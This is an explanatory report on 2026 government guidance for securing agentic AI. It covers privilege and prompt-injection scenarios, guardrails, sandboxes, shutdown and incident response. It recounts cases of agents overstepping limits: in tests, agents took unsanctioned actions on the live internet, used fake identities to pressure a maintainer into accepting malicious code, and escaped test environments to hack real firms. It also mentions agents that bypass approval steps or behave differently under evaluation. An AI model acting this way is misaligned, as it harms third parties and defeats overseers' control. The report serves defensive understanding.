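Privilege risks come from what an agent is allowed to do and how it proves its identity. A calendar bot has too much access if it can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. Agents also use secret keys or tokens to identify themselves to other systems, and anyone who steals a key that several agents share can impersonate any of them.

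Design and configuration risks arise from decisions made before launch. In a scenario that closely resembles the bank's assistant, an organisation builds an agent that sorts customers' support requests and looks up their accounts. It adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on the start-up check and opens account functions that should require a new check each time. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds.

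Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running as long as possible might switch off security updates because they require restarts. In one scenario, a malicious employee asks an agent to install software patches and clean up the firewall logs at the same time. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee isn't in the IT group entitled to ask. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so an agent that passes its tests may not act the same way with customers.

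Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. An agent can treat another agent's false output as trusted input, and a small flaw can make agents hand tasks back and forth until the system runs out of resources. Agents choose tools partly by their descriptions and more often pick tools that are described persuasively, so the agencies recommend a standard, neutral format for descriptions.

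The fifth group, accountability, concerns finding out what happened. If several agents each handle part of a payment, it may be hard to tell which one caused a mistake. Running the same prompt again may produce a different action, and logs can be so long and repetitive that useful entries are hard to find.

The bank can correct an excessive permission the day it finds one, but it has no comparable fix for an agent that discovers an unwanted shortcut. The agencies acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

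### From excessive access to an unauthorised payment

In the scenario for privilege risks, an agent approves purchases and corresponds with suppliers. To reduce friction, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews these permissions only when the agent first goes live. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs.

An attacker then compromises a tool that the agent uses and the owner considered low-risk. Through the tool, the attacker uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Discovery is delayed because no alert goes off and the approvals appear legitimate in the audit log, where they are attributed to a trusted agent. The agencies identify this as a confused deputy problem.

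Several of the recommended controls could have interrupted this sequence. Narrower permissions would have denied the agent access to contracts. A central service that checks authorisation for every request could have refused a payment that did not match an order. The agencies also recommend just-in-time credentials, which give an agent special access only for the job that needs it, and human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. They want designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself could exempt a fraudulent payment.

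Each agent should also have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a registry, and other systems should refuse any agent not listed. At the bank, this would let an investigator distinguish the disputes agent's actions from those of the employee who started it. But it would not have stopped the attacker in the scenario, who worked through the genuine agent, because an identity shows which agent made a request but not whose instructions it was following.

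The guidance also recommends defining explicit control flows, so that an agent's planning cannot lead it to take unauthorised actions, and dividing work among agents with separate roles, such as one that reads and one that acts. Both recommendations resemble the design patterns for resisting prompt injection.

### What the guidance calls a guardrail

The 2023 guidelines had one conditional line about output guardrails. The May guidance has a section on "guardrails and constraints" with six recommendations, but it still uses "guardrails" for very different controls.

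| Recommendation | Kind of control | Does it depend on a model's judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit "do-not-do" rules | Instruction to the agent | Yes, the agent's own |
| Deny lists and safety policies on APIs | Action limit | No, if fixed rules enforce them |
| Constraints the agent cannot override | Action limit, if software outside the agent enforces them | No, under the same condition |
| Layers of filters and anomaly detection | Output guardrail where they check what the agent produces | Some do; fixed rules do not |
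| A second agent that checks new tasks against policy | Output guardrail if another agent wrote the task, otherwise an input check | Yes, the second agent's |
| Review of triggered guardrails and refused actions | Follow-up by staff | No, it depends on the reviewers |

A rule such as "never refund more than £500" can be an instruction in the agent's prompt or an action limit that the payment service enforces. Hidden text in a receipt might cause the agent to ignore the instruction, but it can't change the limit. The agencies call for "declarative safety contracts" that an agent cannot override, but they do not say what should enforce them. A bank that buys an agent should therefore ask the supplier which software enforces each rule.

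Deny lists are deterministic, but they block only what someone thought to include. For tools, the agencies recommend an allow list instead. This would suit the disputes agent because it needs few tools and the bank can name them all.

The second agent can assess a task that no rule anticipated. For example, it might flag a request to refund 400 customers at once because the request makes no sense for a disputes department. But the text that misled the first agent might also mislead the second. The same doubt applies to the recommendation that redundant agents validate each other's outputs. If the agents all run on the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

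Reviewing triggered guardrails can show the bank where someone is probing its defences or where a guardrail is stopping honest customers, though the review does not block anything by itself. The agencies also advise organisations to assess regularly whether an agent can get past guardrails, monitors and human approval. The 2023 guidelines did not include such a test, and the new guidance sets no standard for passing it.

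The guidance gives less attention to output handling. The agencies recommend confirming critical parts of an agent's output against several sources and checking tools' responses for malicious instructions. Developers have to turn to the general frameworks in the appendix, such as OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, for guidance on output encoding.

### AI security within ordinary cyber security

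The agencies advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" that run on ordinary hardware, software and networks. An organisation can therefore apply principles it already uses, such as defence in depth, identity management and incident response.

The procurement scenario supports this position because the attacker got in through a compromised tool, which a team looking only for AI-specific attacks might have missed. A shared framework also makes responsibilities clearer. The bank's team that issues and cancels employees' accounts could do the same for agents, and its security staff could watch the logs for both.

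However, the guidance warns that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and that security tools and standards for agents are immature. A bank might review employees' access every three months, but an agent can create sub-agents mid-task. Putting agents under the existing access policy establishes who is responsible for these sub-agents, but somebody still has to write the rules for them. The guidance is hard to use for this because it recommends more than 100 practices without ranking them.

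For threat modelling, the agencies recommend OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They note that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications focus on the weaknesses of LLMs and may miss some attacks unique to agents. Their further reading includes OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, but they do not match its entries to their own five groups.

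### The incidents of summer 2026

The agencies' scenarios were invented, but real cases followed within three months. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one in detail. In July 2026 the institute ran a cyber security exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

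In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI staff stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time.

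The agents were trying to complete the exercise. No attacker was involved, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they did not break out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as testers commonly do to measure a model's full ability. AISI can't yet say how far the main agent understood that its targets were real.

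AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. It also concludes that containment should not depend on a model's own compliance with its limits. The project's maintainer prevented the worst outcome, but AISI regards this as a narrow escape because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. A later edition of *Cyber roundup*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, drew nearly the opposite lesson, that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. Training staff to be suspicious is worthwhile, but AISI's account better supports the case for barriers.

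In another case, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol escaped their restrictions while OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) for July. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed escapes from test environments that led to break-ins at real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes over the summer, which would mean the companies' monitoring missed most of them.

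These incidents are weak evidence about how an ordinary office agent behaves, because they occurred in tests of hacking ability and AISI had removed safeguards that the public versions have. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The incidents are better evidence that an agent's access determines the harm it can do, since AISI's agents could not have contacted the maintainer without an internet connection.

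### The NCSC's interim advice

The NCSC responded on 4 August with a statement calling for stronger safeguards and continuous oversight, UK Defence Journal reported. On 20 August it published a blog post, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, with practical advice mainly for organisations that give agents significant autonomy. Formal guidance will eventually replace the post.

The NCSC asks these organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and then how much risk they will accept. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) reports that the NCSC warns against relying solely on the safeguards built into a model or service, because someone may bypass them or they may be too weak for the task. The NCSC also warns against relying solely on prompts. During a long task, software may compress the agent's earlier context and lose an important restriction,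 so critical instructions may need repeating, whereas a limit enforced by the payment service still applies if the agent loses the instruction.

The central technical measure is a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls which files, computers and networks a program can reach. The NCSC says that agents should always run in one. The network should block all connections except those on an allow list. If an agent needs wider internet access, a proxy (a program that relays its traffic) can hold unusual connections until a person approves them. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unlimited access to complete isolation, with the model running locally. A similar scale for computing ends with dedicated hardware.

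The disputes agent would need connections to the case files, the payment service, the email server and the model. A default-deny network would stop hidden text from making it contact a fraudster's website, but the agent could still email one customer's details to the wrong shop, because the bank has to allow email. The NCSC also warns that agents could find and exploit any flaws in the sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their settings.

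Each agent should have a unique identity and only the credentials its task requires, with the shortest practical lifetime. Mascellino notes that the NCSC counts everything those credentials give access to as part of the "blast radius", the area a failure could damage. The proxy can also add credentials to an agent's requests so that the agent never holds them. This protects particularly well against prompt injection, because an injected instruction can't make an agent reveal credentials it doesn't have.

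The NCSC distinguishes systems in which people approve each action, watch and can intervene, or play no part. It recommends human oversight for riskier uses, with named people responsible for what the agent does. A bank might at first run its agent only in office hours, then allow night-time work once the controls have proved effective. The NCSC also encourages operators to make their agents' traffic easy to trace, so that an outsider who notices strange activity knows whom to contact.

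Operators should always be able to shut an agent down immediately. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, so they should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model. The bank would need a record of which of the disputes agent's refunds were still in progress, since halting the agent would not recall a payment already sent.

### Ten practices for incidents without an attacker

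Many existing incident plans assume that someone has attacked the system. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, proposes separating incidents in which an attacker compromises the AI system, for example through prompt injection or data poisoning, from those in which the system's misuse or malfunction causes harm.

The October practices concern control incidents, a kind of malfunction that NIST, NSA and CISA define as an agent taking significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition includes implicit policies, so an action can count even if the operator never wrote down a rule against it. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it.

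If the disputes agent paid a refund because it followed instructions in hidden text, that would be a prompt injection, but if it found a way around the approval step because approval was slowing it down, that would be a control incident. The bank may not know which has happened when it first notices the missing money, so it should preserve the evidence for both. The agencies also count near-misses, such as a failed attempt to get around the approval step, because these can reveal a weak control before it leads to damage.

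| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build the organisation's and staff's readiness to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
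| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they emphasise unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. A bank is not the main audience, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

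The first practice repeats familiar advice on least privilege and allow lists, and adds new advice that reflects the summer's events. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They should limit communication between agents and, where possible, discard infrastructure after one use. They should also look for places, inside and outside their own systems, where an agent could leave something behind. In AISI's exercise, for example, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left on a public website, and discarding the test machines would not have removed those accounts.

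The agencies want drills, severity scores and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. They also recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls, but that AI systems do so only where a mistake could not harm critical systems.

Johnson adds that the document cautions against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that AI companies were doing almost exactly this because their researchers could not read so much data themselves. A bank with a few hundred disputes a day could have people review a useful share of them, but a company that runs agents around the clock can't simply replace its monitors with staff. It can use action limits to depend less on the monitors.

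The practices also call for independent auditors, and for executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. According to Johnson, critics argue that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations for outside testing, and question why the companies do not use more established security firms.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Two of the playbook's recommendations, the reporting channel and coordination with affected parties, do concern victims. But the company that runs the agent carries out both, and because the practices are voluntary, they give victims no way to compel the company to disclose anything.

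More guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that the May workshop drew more than 400 participants. The areas it lists for future work include updating NIST's general incident-response guide and clarifying what developers, deployers and users each have to do. The bank would need to know each party's responsibilities if its disputes agent misbehaved while running on another company's model.

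### Low-risk tasks only

The May guidance says that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should also put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. The agencies suggest that organisations consider abolishing a low-value process instead of automating it.

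The rule conflicts with how organisations already use agents. The guidance opens by stating that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, and CISA (2026) announced it with a similar remark about "mission-critical environments". The NCSC's blog post, which New Business reprinted, describes agents more cautiously as "starting to appear in real organisations". The guidance gives no figures, so it is unclear how many organisations already break the rule. It also gives no advice on whether those organisations should switch their agents off.

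Read strictly, the rule would exclude even the bank's existing assistant, because customers' transactions are sensitive. It would also exclude the procurement and support agents in the agencies' own scenarios. The agencies seem to expect riskier uses anyway, since they recommend that several agents and a person approve "high stakes" actions. They are also milder in their conclusion, where they advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* similarly quotes the NCSC's advice to "start small".

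There is still a good case for the strict version. A manager can apply it before buying anything, without working through more than 100 practices. If nobody can reliably validate an agent's security, a bank that gives an agent important work is relying partly on luck. The summer's incidents strengthened this argument, because even specialists in testing dangerous models misjudged what their agents would do with internet access.

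A larger weakness is that the agencies do not define "low-risk", and a task's description can be a poor guide to its risk. AISI's agents had only an exercise to solve, and the attacker in the procurement scenario got in through a tool that everyone considered minor. Even arranging a phone call with a customer is risky if the agent can open every account. The bank should therefore rate an agent's access as well as its task. The NCSC's August advice is more useful here because it begins with the agent's autonomy and the consequences of failure. However, it drops the clear limit and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

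The bank can more practically divide the work by whether an action can be reversed. The disputes agent could collect evidence and open cases, since an employee can close a case opened by mistake, but a person would release the money. If the agent already pays refunds, the bank can follow the May guidance's advice on phased deployment by withdrawing that permission and restoring it gradually as test results justify it.
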